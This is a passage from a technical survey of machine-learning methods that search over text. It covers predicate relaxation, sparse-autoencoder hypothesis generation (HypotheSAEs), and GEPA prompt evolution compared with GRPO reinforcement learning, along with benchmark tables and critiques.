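3. The language model sees the sorted texts and suggests predicates such as "is about food" and "gives instructions".
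4. The program calculates the loss with each suggestion. If "is about food" is true of exactly the four cooking texts, the loss falls to 16.6. If "gives instructions" is true of only three of them, it falls to 16.9. The program keeps "is about food". It would have restored the old predicate if no suggestion had done better.

Before the first iteration, the program fits all the directions together and converts each one into words. In their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues then run ten iterations like the one above.

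### What the vector adds

They tested the method on collections with known answers. For clustering, they used five collections of 2,048 texts with four to 21 topics. For classification, they used 5,000 newspaper articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. The scores below are F1, which reaches 1 when the learned predicates pick out exactly the same texts as the true ones.

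| Version | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without refinement | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Without relaxation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

In the prompting version, a language model reads samples and writes predicates until it has enough, with no selection among them. The version without refinement stops after the first conversion into words. The version without relaxation still replaces weak predicates, but it tries five random suggestions from the language model instead of the five that best match a direction.

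That last version is close to the ordinary propose-and-score search, and using the vector improves on it by eight points on clustering and time series and five on classification. Scoring and replacing predicates without the vector improves on plain prompting by 29 points on clustering and 17 on classification.

The vector was more useful when there were many topics to find. On news articles with four broad topics, F1 was 0.86 with or without it. On congressional bills with 21 topics, the vector raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.45. The vector also needs good embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues used an encoding with no information about which texts are alike, average clustering F1 was 0.50, lower than with random suggestions.

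In an appendix, they compare their clusters with those from K-means, a standard algorithm that groups embeddings around average points and produces no descriptions. K-means scored 0.65, so describing the clusters in words barely lowered the average score. A topic model, which represents each topic as a list of weighted words, scored 0.43. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, K-means did better, scoring 0.75 against their 0.68. One of the predicates learned there was "a specific species of plant or animal", which is sensible but covers two of the official classes.

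These tests favour words to some extent, because people had already given every topic a short name. A collection whose real structure has no short name would show more clearly what is lost in the conversion to words. Zhong and colleagues don't compare their classification model with a trained network, since they wanted explanations rather than the best predictions.

One application compared the prompts on which users preferred Llama-3-70B with those on which they preferred Claude 3 Opus. According to the learned predicates, Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical questions and code, which matched a manual analysis by the people who run the comparison site. Another application clustered maths problems, with the language model told to describe the skills needed to solve them, and recovered all five labelled areas of mathematics. The instruction to describe skills affects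 only the conversion into words, so the gradient steps still follow whatever differences are prominent in the embeddings.

The main drawback is the number of interpreter calls. Trying about 100 predicates on one set of 1,024 chatbot queries took about 100,000 calls. Some of the resulting descriptions also overlapped heavily.

### Choosing features before naming them

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid most of those calls by deciding which features matter before putting any of them into words. Their method, HypotheSAEs, depends on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few features on a long list. For an embedding e, it computes

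z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c)) and ê = Vz + b,

where z holds the feature values and ê is the rebuilt embedding. TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ê as close as possible to e. For restaurant reviews, the embedding has 1,536 numbers and the list has 1,024 features, of which at most 32 can be active in one review. With so few available for each review, the features tend to correspond to recognisable things, such as food poisoning or plans to return. This training doesn't use the star ratings.

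The rest of the method has four steps:

1. The SAE converts every text into a list of feature values.
2. A Lasso regression predicts the target, such as the star rating, from these values. Lasso penalises the total size of the coefficients, which makes most of them exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until 20 features remain.
3. For each of the 20, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. It does this three times. GPT-4o-mini tries out each description on 200 texts, and the program keeps the one that best separates strong from weak activation.
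4. GPT-4o-mini applies the 20 descriptions to held-out texts, and a new regression predicts the target from these yes-or-no answers. A hypothesis counts as confirmed if its coefficient differs from zero with a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20.

Movva and colleagues prove an inequality that explains why the names have to match the features closely. Let S be the separation, the gap in the average target between texts that have a property and texts that don't. For a target between 0 and 1,

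S(name) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(name false), P(feature off)).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the name is true, and recall is how often the name is true when the feature is active.

Suppose a feature with a separation of 0.30 is active in 10% of texts, and its name is also true of 10% of texts. If precision and recall are both 90%, the name's separation is at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.19. If both are 70%, the inequality guarantees nothing. The confirmed hypotheses about news headlines had separations between 0.09 and 0.26. For features that weak, the inequality would often guarantee nothing, and the test on held-out texts is much better evidence.

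### Forty-five confirmed hypotheses

Movva and colleagues used three real datasets. The tasks were to predict which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a Yelp review gave a restaurant, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. In the table, "relaxed predicates" is the 2024 method. BERTopic clusters the embeddings and uses a language model to label the clusters. R² is the share of the variation in star ratings that the hypotheses explain.

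| Method | Confirmed, out of 60 | Headlines, AUC | Congress, AUC | Yelp, R² | Cost and time on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| Relaxed predicates | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 | $11.02, 9.6 hours |

HypotheSAEs confirmed more than twice as many hypotheses as HypoGeniC, which searches with a language model alone, but its lead in prediction was small, and HypoGeniC did slightly better on Yelp. The two measures differ because a hypothesis is confirmed only if it adds information beyond the other 19. HypoGeniC tests its hypotheses one at a time and kept near-duplicates such as "complains about poor customer service or rude staff" and "complains about poor service or unhelpful staff". Lasso chooses the 20 features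 as a set, so it is less likely to select near-duplicates. Some of HypoGeniC's most predictive Yelp hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, also nearly restate the rating.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. HypotheSAEs also learned from 114,000 speech excerpts and 200,000 reviews, while HypoGeniC and the relaxed predicates had at most 20,000 of each. Movva and colleagues set that limit because running either method on all the reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about a dollar and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. These results are strong evidence that HypotheSAEs is faster and cheaper to run, but they don't show that it needs less data. Only the comparison on headlines gave every method the same training data, about 8,800 pairs.

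A confirmed hypothesis can also be nearly useless or misleading. With 12,000 held-out excerpts from Congress, even tiny effects can be confirmed. The hypothesis "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was confirmed but separates the parties by only one percentage point. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was again "I ask unanimous consent", which probably marks the majority party rather than Republicans. All the speeches came from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so testing on held-out speeches couldn't reveal the problem.

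Still, the hypotheses added to earlier research. Economists had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the parties, and counts of those phrases gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 confirmed hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. The earlier list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while the corresponding hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

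Movva and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover known answers. They labelled each Wikipedia article by whether it belonged to any of five topics, then used each method to look for the topics. HypotheSAEs had an F1 of 0.58, BERTopic 0.48, and the other two methods 0.15 each. The researchers gave HypotheSAEs some help by widening the range of example articles GPT-4o read until its descriptions were about as specific as the topics. When GPT-4o read only the most strongly activating articles, its descriptions were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responded to European leaders in general.

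### Accuracy lost when a feature gets a name

To find where accuracy was lost, Movva and colleagues fitted a simple predictor at four stages: on the original embeddings, on all the SAE features, on the 20 selected features, and on the yes-or-no answers for the 20 descriptions.

The biggest loss came at a different stage for each dataset. On headlines, AUC fell by 0.08 between the embeddings and the full set of SAE features, before any features were named. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. On Congress, the only loss came from reducing 4,096 features to 20. On Yelp, the biggest loss came from naming the features, which lowered R² by 0.06.

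Possible reasons for the Yelp loss include poor descriptions, mistakes by GPT-4o-mini in applying good ones, and the use of yes-or-no answers, which leave out how strongly a feature was active. CLIP's graded scores kept that kind of information for images.

Another experiment on Yelp shows how much the wording matters. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten descriptions of each of the 20 features. R² was 0.76 with the description that best matched each feature and 0.61 with the worst. For one feature, the best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings on its own, while the worst, about managers trying to respond to a problem, explained 0.3%.

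Checking several descriptions isn't always necessary, though. On Congress, using the first description of each feature without checking it lowered the cost from $1.29 to $0.15. The number of confirmed hypotheses fell from 15 to 14, and AUC stayed at 0.70.

### Later uses and disagreements

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE that others had trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 features, most of which already had descriptions. To compare two collections of text, their program counts how often each feature is active in each collection and lists the biggest differences. It then relabels the top 200 features, and a language model summarises them. When they compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models, the top hypothesis was that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguous questions. A language-model judge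 found this behaviour 20 percentage points more often in Grok-4's answers.

Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE and found smaller differences on average. Kempf and colleagues, by contrast, had found the two approaches roughly equal. The SAE was also better at finding rare combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual pairings, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the pairings, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only when the texts were shuffled into certain orders.

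The existing feature descriptions were sometimes only loosely related to the real difference. For example, when one set of answers had an organised tone, a top feature was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content".

Because Lasso is an ordinary regression, researchers can replace it with one that accounts for other variables. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this with variables the researcher names in advance. For example, a researcher studying speeches from several Congresses could control for which party held the majority. This changes how the SAE's features are selected but not the features themselves.

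Other recent results are much less favourable to HypotheSAEs. Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen's hypotheses predict better, and *HypoForge* (2026) puts HypotheSAEs last among the methods it compares:

| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.208 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.472 |
| Language model without examples | 0.516 |
| Language model with a few examples | 0.522 |
| HypoForge | 0.648 |

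A language model given no examples scored more than twice as high as HypotheSAEs, and higher than HypoGeniC. This suggests that a model could guess many of the hypotheses that score well on the benchmark from what it learned in training. Such a test would put HypotheSAEs at a disadvantage, because its language model only names features that the regression has already selected and can't propose hypotheses from prior knowledge.

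*Position*, by Peng, Movva and the three colleagues with whom they developed HypotheSAEs, argues that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts but may be less useful for acting on known ones, where they have often done poorly. This distinction may partly explain the disagreement. If the right hypotheses are already familiar, asking a language model for them is simpler. But the argument needs to be tested on a problem whose answer the examiners know but a language model would find hard to guess, such as HypoBench's reversed admission rules.

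### Is this still a search over text?

In the 2024 method, the vector determines which predicates the program tries, but the program keeps a predicate only if it lowers the loss when the interpreter applies it. The program then fits the next vector to work alongside the predicates already chosen. I would call this a search over text with a numerical guide. The 2022 system for describing differences between collections was similar in that a trained RoBERTa network chose the examples that GPT-3 read.

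In HypotheSAEs, Lasso chooses the features before any of them has a name. Candidate names are then scored on how well they match a feature, not on how well they predict the target. If a predictive feature has no good name, the program doesn't choose another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features in a similar way, says hypotheses are generated even earlier, when the SAE is first trained on an outside collection of texts. On that view, most of the search is over before anyone supplies the dataset, and a concept that the SAE never learned can't appear among the results.

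The final predictions, however, depend on the written descriptions. In Movva and colleagues' test, the interpreter is given only a description and a text, so what the SAE has learned can improve the predictions only if it is captured in the description or in the 20 regression weights. This is close to the condition Christiano set for his reader, who could learn about the data only from Z. It differs from Barnes's idea of a network with written notes on its parts, where the network would still make the predictions even if the notes were wrong.

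Neither method includes Christiano's other term, the human prior, so a person has to check for absurd or accidental rules after the search. This is at least practical with 20 named features. Someone who knows how Congress works could delete "I ask unanimous consent" and refit the regression in seconds. They would also need to notice that mentions of Senate committee hearings and of the scheduling of votes, two other confirmed signs of a Republican speaker, may also result from Republicans holding the majority.

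## Evolving instructions compared with reinforcement learning

Most of the searches described so far had a label for every input, such as a speaker's party or a review's star rating. But many tasks people give language models have no label for the step that matters. For example, a program might answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. People can mark its final answer right or wrong, but nobody has written down the best query for the second search.

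The instruction that tells the model how to write that query is still a hypothesis, because it contains claims about what leads to a right answer. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the original instruction only named the inputs (the question and a summary of what the first search found) and the output (a query). The optimised version says that the first search often covers only one entity, and that the missing documents often involve something broader or related that the summary mentions. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region. That advice could be wrong for another collection of questions, where following it would lower the score.

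Here the interpreter is the whole program that follows the instruction, and the score is its average reward over many trials, called rollouts. In each rollout, the program runs on one example and an evaluator scores the result. Some of the advice, such as not to paraphrase the question, isn't true or false and helps only if the model tends to make that mistake, so the resulting instructions reflect the model's habits as well as the task.

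*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) summarises three earlier methods of searching for instructions. In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a language model guesses instructions from examples, and the program keeps those with the highest scores. OPRO shows the model how earlier instructions scored, and ProTeGi has the model criticise an instruction's mistakes before editing the instruction. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a population of candidate instructions.

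### From a failed trial to a new instruction

GEPA starts with a training set, a validation set and one simple version of the program. It scores that version on every validation example, then repeats these steps until its budget of trials runs out:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its instructions to change. A program may have several, and GEPA takes them in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on three training examples and saves the traces, which include the model's reasoning and the results of any searches. It also saves the evaluator's written comments.
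3. A language model reads all of this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instruction.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples and discards it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

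The obvious choice in step 1 would be the candidate with the highest average so far. GEPA instead chooses among the candidates that have the best score on at least one validation example. Here is an invented case with three prompts and four examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
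| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

B ties with A on the first example, but A does at least as well on all the others, so GEPA rules B out. That leaves A leading on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with 1/4. C has the lowest average, but it is the only prompt that handles example 4, so it may contain a rule worth building on.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a version of GEPA that always revised the best-scoring prompt so far, and its average score over four tasks fell from 61.3 to 54.9. In the search they illustrate, this version found one better prompt at the start and used the rest of its budget without improving on it.

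### Learning from rewards alone

The rival method is reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which changes the model's weights and leaves the instruction alone. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε),

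where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A gradient step makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose 3 of 12 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 12 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GEPA's reflecting model can still read a failed attempt and suggest what to change. This ability to use failed attempts is the main reason to expect GEPA to need fewer trials.

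### Results on five tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 trials on each task. HotpotQA contains questions that can only be answered by combining information from several Wikipedia articles. In HoVer, the program must find all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers obey constraints such as using a word three times. In PUPA, the goal is to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details.

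| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 19.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 13.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 5.2 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 2.7 |

GEPA's average lead is 10.1 points. With about 300 test examples per task, its leads on HotpotQA and HoVer are too large to attribute to chance, but its lead on IFBench could be due to chance.

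The first version of the paper covered only these four tasks. The current version adds two mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO won on one of them, AIME-2025, by 38% to 32%. Counting that result lowers GEPA's average lead to 6.9 points over five tasks. AIME-2025 has only 30 questions, and the model answered each one five times, so GRPO won by nine answers out of 150, which could also be chance.

GEPA's two largest leads came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the evaluator's comments listed the articles that the program still had to find. GRPO received only a number. The ability to use such comments is a real advantage of learning in words, but it means that GEPA both got more information from each trial and used it differently.

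GEPA also works on models whose weights aren't public. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score over the four tasks from 52.7 to 67.0. A variant called GEPA+Merge, which combines instructions from two candidates, reached 68.7. On Qwen3-8B, GEPA+Merge did worse than plain GEPA, and its IFBench score was 28.2, well below that of the starting prompt.

### Trials for learning and trials for checking

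Agrawal and colleagues say GEPA used up to 35 times fewer trials than GRPO. The table shows how many trials GEPA took to reach its best prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Task | All trials | Trials on training examples | Passes through the validation set | Times fewer than GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,438 | 737 | 19 | 3.7 |
| HoVer | 6,858 | 558 | 21 | 3.5 |
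| PUPA | 2,157 | 269 | 17 | 11 |
| IFBench | 678 | 79 | 2 | 35 |

The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA gained almost nothing. On the two tasks with large leads, GEPA used between a quarter and a third of GRPO's trials.

About nine in ten of GEPA's trials were on validation examples. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the reflecting model never reads these trials, so they only help to select candidates. That selection determines which prompts GEPA rewrites and which one it returns, so the search still learns from them. GRPO also used the validation set, once every 20 steps. With 300 examples, that would come to 7,500 trials over a full run, which the figure of 24,000 leaves out.

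GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score much sooner, after 306 to 1,179 trials across tasks. Only 6 to 179 of these were on training examples. The six trials were one batch of three examples run with the old prompt and then the new one, so the first rewrite was enough on that task. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) explains that GEPA's software records the trial count for a candidate before testing it on the full validation set. The 306 trials therefore seem to include 300 for the starting prompt but none for the full test that showed the new prompt was better.

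GEPA needed fewer trials than reinforcement learning, which matters when each trial involves slow or expensive tools. Both methods had the same labelled examples, 150 for training and 300 for validation on most of the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that GEPA needs fewer of them. The search also took little compute, because the reflecting model wrote only 17 to 64 revisions per task for Qwen3-8B.

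### How good was the GRPO baseline?

After 24,000 trials, GRPO had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Results this poor suggest that the training may not have worked properly. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, including different learning rates. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). It also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the whole run, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times, but they may be smaller steps.

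Agrawal and colleagues checked whether LoRA was limiting GRPO's performance by training all of the model's weights on a simpler version of HoVer. GEPA still led GRPO by a similar margin, which suggests that LoRA doesn't explain the lead, though they tested this on only one task.

GRPO might also have caught up with more trials. Agrawal and colleagues say that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues write that changing the prompt alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Agrawal is one of that paper's three joint first authors, so GEPA's developers don't claim that it replaces reinforcement learning.

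Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They built a prompt search similar to GEPA, but without a separate set of examples for choosing prompts. They tested it with DeepSeek-v3.1 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and with gpt-oss-120b on questions that require web-style searching. The last column shows results for their method of training prompts and weights together.

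| Test | Starting model | Prompt search | GRPO | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Searching | not given | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

On mathematics, the two methods score about the same when used separately. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of one or two points mean little. GRPO worked properly here, raising the HMMT score by more than ten points. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the number of answers GRPO sampled per problem, its scores rose by only about half a point on the two tests they repeated, so more trials don't always help GRPO much.

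On the searching task, GRPO won by ten points, although some of the questions came from HotpotQA, where GEPA had won by 19. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues' reflecting model was given the right answer and which attempts had failed, while GEPA's was also given a list of the missing articles. The programs and models were different too. Ten points is only six or seven of the test's 64 questions, so GRPO's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

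### What the reflecting model needs

A strong reflecting model could put its own knowledge into the prompt, which would make the search look better at learning than it is. Zhou and Cheng avoided this by using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompts. They used a search similar to GEPA's and compared nine strategies that differed mainly in what the reflecting model was given. In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training examples using the current prompt, then wrote five new prompts. In most strategies, it was given three examples before writing each new prompt.

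The table shows test accuracy for five of the nine, averaged over three evaluations. The balanced mix contains either two failures and one success or two successes and one failure. For the last column, the model rewrote the prompt without seeing any examples, and the program then tested the rewrites on examples as usual.

| Dataset | Starting prompt | Failures only | Balanced mix | Random mix | No examples or quick test | No examples, then tested |
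|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 67.7 | 62.2 | 47.3 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.7 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Average | 45.9 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 47.3 | 50.4 |

Small models can write useful revisions, but the gains vary by dataset. Revising from failures alone gave the highest average score, eight points above the starting prompt, but most of that gain came from LiveBench-Math. The average gain on the other four datasets was 1.5 points. The best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came from a strategy that ended up keeping the starting prompt.

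On LiveBench-Math, the prompt that was learned from failures corrected 64% of the previously wrong answers and made 7.5% of the previously right ones wrong. The model didn't need to be shown its successes, which Cui and colleagues included to protect cases the prompt already handled. Zhou and Cheng don't claim that the model got better at reasoning. Answers that ran past a length limit counted as wrong, so some of the gain could have come from the prompt keeping answers short.

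In the last column, rewriting prompts without evidence and then testing the results gained 4.5 points on average, more than half the gain from rewriting based on failures. Some of reflection's improvement must therefore come from the model's general ideas about good prompts, combined with ordinary selection, rather than from learning from traces.

A much stronger reflecting model can still write revisions that transfer poorly to other tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on command-line tasks, using GPT-5.5 to write the revisions. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second. The new lines were lessons named after individual tasks, and they appeared to include details of the training tasks, which is consistent with the poor transfer. These lessons resemble the Number Game rule that lists only the four numbers already seen.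 GEPA has no prior to penalise such a list, and its standard prompt for the reflecting model includes a request for all "niche and domain specific factual information".

Asking the model to include facts from the examples can also help. In Zhou and Cheng's test on HotpotQA, doing so gave 43.6%, while forbidding it gave 37.3%, about the same as the starting prompt. SkillOpt, a related method, reduces the risk of bloated prompts by limiting how many edits each step can make. It accepts an edit only if the score on held-out examples beats the best so far, and it keeps a record of rejected edits so that the model is less likely to propose them again (*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, 2026).

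### Training weights and instructions together

Researchers have started to train prompts and weights together, since the same trials can be used to improve both. In Zhang and colleagues' method, E-SPL, the model answers each problem five times under each of three prompts. The program uses the answers to update the weights and to rank the prompts by how well the model did with them. A fixed copy of the original model then edits the best prompt, with at most two suggested changes per problem. This copy wrote better edits than the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues warn that weaker models may not be able to do this editing at all.

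E-SPL beat both separate methods on every test. On AIME 2025, searching for a prompt first and then training the weights scored 58.1%, while doing both together scored 60.6%. On BeyondAIME, three runs of E-SPL averaged 44.8%, while GRPO with the same number of answers per problem scored 39.2%. The extra reflection made each training step take about 20% longer.

Tiwari and colleagues' version, Fast-Slow Training, runs GEPA before each set of six weight updates and trains the model under several of the resulting prompts. With Qwen3 models, it reached the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on two tasks and about 70% of the steps on another. These step counts leave out the trials GEPA uses. *P^2O* (2026) accounts for search trials by limiting the prompt search to two per training example in each pass and giving ordinary GRPO the same total as its own method,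 eight trials.

Tiwari and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores to estimate where each method would level off:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Finding evidence for claims (hard HoVer) | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These are extrapolations, but they suggest that prompts add something that longer training of the weights wouldn't.

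Keeping some of the lessons in the prompt also leaves the weights closer to where they started, which makes later learning easier. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model couldn't learn the hard HoVer task, and its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, it learned the task almost as well as a copy that had skipped the mathematics training.

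Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompt holds strategies a person could state, while the weights hold skills that are hard to put into words. They didn't measure this directly, but it would fit with Barnes's doubt that anyone could write out what AlphaFold has learned, and with the large gain from GRPO on the searching task.

People can at least correct the part that is in words. One rule that E-SPL learned gives a formula for the largest whole number that divides every value of a certain kind of polynomial. The formula is only a lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues fixed the mistake by rewriting the rule. The mistake might never have shown up in the score, because a rule that is usually right still helps the model solve problems.

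## What limits the search

Gradient descent can make many thousands of small corrections to a network's weights, each in a direction calculated from the errors. Searches over text try far fewer candidates. These searches differ from one another mainly in what guides the next candidate and how the final one is chosen.

| Search | Candidates | What guides the next one | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
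| Andreas and colleagues | 10 or 100 sentences | Nothing, since there is one round | Loss on the task's few examples |
| D5 | 60 predicates | Nothing, since there is one round | Estimated gap between the two corpora |
| Verbalized machine learning | One rewrite per step | Errors on the latest batch | Nothing, since it accepts every rewrite |
| Hypothesis Search | 64 hypotheses, condensed to eight | Error messages and wrong outputs | The example pairs |
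| HypoGeniC | A bank of up to 20 | Examples the bank got wrong | Training accuracy |
| HypotheSAEs | Three names for each of 20 features | A regression that picks the features | How well the name matches the feature |
| GEPA | 17 to 64 rewrites | Traces and comments from three examples | Average score on validation examples |

With so few candidates, a search can fail because the proposer never writes a good hypothesis, because the errors don't help it write a better one, because a worse hypothesis outscores a good one by chance, or because the text has become too long to repair.

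### What the proposer already believes

GPT-4 failed to write a correct hypothesis for 51 of the 100 ARC puzzles, even with 64 attempts at each. Showing the proposer more examples can help only if it uses them. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) tested whether it does by removing the examples.

GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses for each of five tasks. Three of the tasks were to recognise fake hotel reviews, unhealthy online comments and funny Reddit posts. The fourth was to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, and the fifth was to predict when GPT-4o would wrongly claim to see an object in a picture. The prompt always described the task, and in half of the runs it also included labelled examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the five hypotheses over all five tasks, in per cent.

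| Method | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Refinement | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| HypoGeniC | 63.8 | 63.0 |

Showing the proposer labeled examples made almost no difference. Refinement added about four points with or without them, because in both cases the program used the labels to rank earlier hypotheses by their accuracy on a validation set and showed the proposer the best ones.

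GPT-4o wrote hypotheses about the X-rays in one round without seeing an image, and they averaged 72.4%. Xiao and colleagues' paragraph, learned from 100 X-rays, had scored 74%. The test images differed, but most of what that paragraph contained may have been in GPT-4o before the training.

Liu and colleagues also gave the proposer misleading examples. Flipping the labels lowered average accuracy only from 63% to 60%. If the proposer had followed the flipped labels, it would have described the wrong class, and accuracy would have fallen to about 37%. Random labels, or examples from only one class, usually changed accuracy by less than three points. Hotel reviews were the exception, with flipped labels lowering accuracy by about 4.5 points and changing nearly half of the predictions.

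In a smaller test, the model received six supposedly positive texts, up to five of which were really negative. It had to propose a hypothesis about positive sentiment and cite the texts that supported it. Even when five texts were negative, it typically cited only the one positive text.

These results come from 2024 models tested on tasks where a well-read person could guess much of the answer. On HypoBench's artificial tasks, by contrast, the best models recovered far more of the voting and personality rules when given data than without it.

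Tests on newer models also show proposers learning things they couldn't have guessed. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Zhan Shi, 2026) reports searches with GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly on tasks whose starting prompts left out necessary facts. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, but the category names appeared only in the feedback on errors. The starting prompt scored zero, and the search raised the score to 37.2%. With one added sentence telling the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, the search reached 85.6%. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a task whose starting prompt already listed every option.

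People can also widen the range of proposals by reformulating the problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied searches over programs for better mathematical bounds. On one problem, every method reached 0.3521 with the published formulation, where lower is better. After they reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Relaxation similarly widens searches over predicates, since a vector can pick out a group of texts that the proposer would not have described.

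### Reading the errors or drawing again

A refinement loop that rewrites a text 50 times gets 50 chances to write a good one, so it might do as well if the model never saw the errors that are meant to guide each rewrite.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether written criticism works like a gradient. If it did, training on wrong answers should ruin the result. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. In some runs, they replaced the right answers to the 30 training questions with wrong ones, and test accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three benchmarks. Removing the answers altogether lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles.

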